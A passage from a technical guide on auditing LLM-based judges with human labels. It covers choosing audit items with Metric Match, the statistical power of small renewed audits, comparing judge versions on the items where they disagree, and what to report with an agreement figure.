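Renewing the labels every year causes other problems. WMT removed two language pairs from the 2026 contest because it couldn't be sure of getting human ratings for them. The rating method also changed in 2026, when annotators saw three translations side by side, so a metric's correlation with human ratings that year isn't directly comparable with its 2025 correlation. Any team that renews its audit set has this comparison problem, and can solve it by also running the old evaluator on the new labels.

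### Letting models choose the audit items

Judges can score every output cheaply, and random sampling makes no use of those scores. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use them to decide which items people should label:

1. The judge and several other language models score every item.
2. The team calculates how well the judge's scores correlate with the other models' scores over the whole collection.
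3. It draws 20 random subsets, each as large as it can afford to label.
4. It keeps the subset in which that correlation is closest to the value for the whole collection.
5. People label this subset, and the team reports how well their scores correlate with the judge's.

Across 15 datasets and four measures of correlation, Metric Match had an average error 18.7% smaller than random selection, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. These figures are consistent because error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a method with 18.7% less error should need about 34% fewer labels for the same accuracy. On one medical dataset, Metric Match saved just over $1,000. It also did better than random selection in 65% of comparisons at deciding whether a judge clears a threshold.

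No human label reaches the judge this way, so the judge can't fit the audit labels. But the sample depends on models, and Unell and colleagues deliberately give up the guarantee of an unbiased estimate. If the models' scores carry no information about human opinion, the method is about as good as picking a subset at random. Errors that the judge and the other models share are a greater worry, because a subset can match their correlation perfectly and still contain too few of those errors. The usual confidence interval also assumes a random sample. Metric Match therefore suits quick checks during development better than final certification. Because the choice of items depends on the judge's scores, a new version of the judge needs a new subset.

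### What a small renewed audit can detect

A team may not be able to afford new labels for every audit. Unell and colleagues put the cost of labelling by expert oncologists at up to 500 dollars an hour. If each label took an hour, 300 labels would cost up to 150,000 dollars and 50 would cost up to 25,000.

Suppose an earlier audit found 85% agreement, and the team wants to know whether the judge has become worse. It sets a limit on the number of mismatches that an unchanged judge would reach only 3% to 4% of the time. The chance of detecting a real fall is then:

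| New labels | Alarm at | Fall to 80% | Fall to 75% | Fall to 70% | Fall to 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 mismatches | 19% | 49% | 78% | 93% |
| 100 | 22 mismatches | 35% | 79% | 97% | over 99% |
| 300 | 57 mismatches | 69% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

An audit of 50 labels will usually detect a judge that a model update has broken, or one whose 85% score came largely from memorised labels, but it will usually miss a five-point drop. If the judge stays the same, the team can collect 50 labels a month and pool them, reaching 300 after six months. Very small audits are hardly worth running, and the software that accompanies *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reports no statistics for fewer than 15 labels.

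A change of annotator can look like a change in the judge. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 82.4% of 102 claims and with the other on 94.1% of 101 different claims. The next audit should therefore include some of the annotators from the previous one.

Comparing a new version with the old one takes far fewer labels. If both give the same yes-or-no verdict on an item, both match the person or neither does, so the item can't affect the difference in their agreement with people. If the team runs both versions on 1,000 new outputs and the versions disagree on 100, it needs to label only those 100. If people side with the new version on 60 of them, its agreement is two percentage points higher ((60 − 40) / 1,000), with a standard error of about one point. Labelling 100 randomly chosen outputs instead would give a standard error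 of about three points. Labels on the disagreements can show which version is better, but not whether either is good enough, so the team still needs a random sample for the certificate.

### What to report with an agreement figure

Readers can judge how independent an audit was only if the team describes what happened to the labels. Six entries are enough, shown here for an imaginary judge of customer-service replies:

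| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Labels that touched the evaluator, and how | 200 labels read while rewriting the prompt, 8 of them used as examples; 400 more used to set the threshold |
| Unit of the split | Prompt; the same three annotators labelled both parts |
| Audit size and sampling | 300 replies to 300 prompts, drawn at random from March; annotators did not see the verdicts |
| Agreement and interval | 84%, with a 95% interval from 79% to 88%, and the full table of verdicts |
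| Earlier audits on the same items | Two, both of which returned only "fail" |
| Overlap found | No exact copies; 11 prompts with a shared run of eight words and 3 more above 0.95 similarity, all removed from the building labels before the final tuning |

The entry on labels should include uses that didn't change any model weights, because readers can't infer those from a description of the training data. The entry can be short. For example, Weng and colleagues state in one sentence that they did not use their human judgments to construct, compute or train with the reward.

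A small audit needs a confidence interval method designed for small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* warns against using bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data, for audits with fewer than 100 items. The entry on overlap should state which check was used and its cut-off, because "no overlap found" is weak evidence if the only check compared file names.
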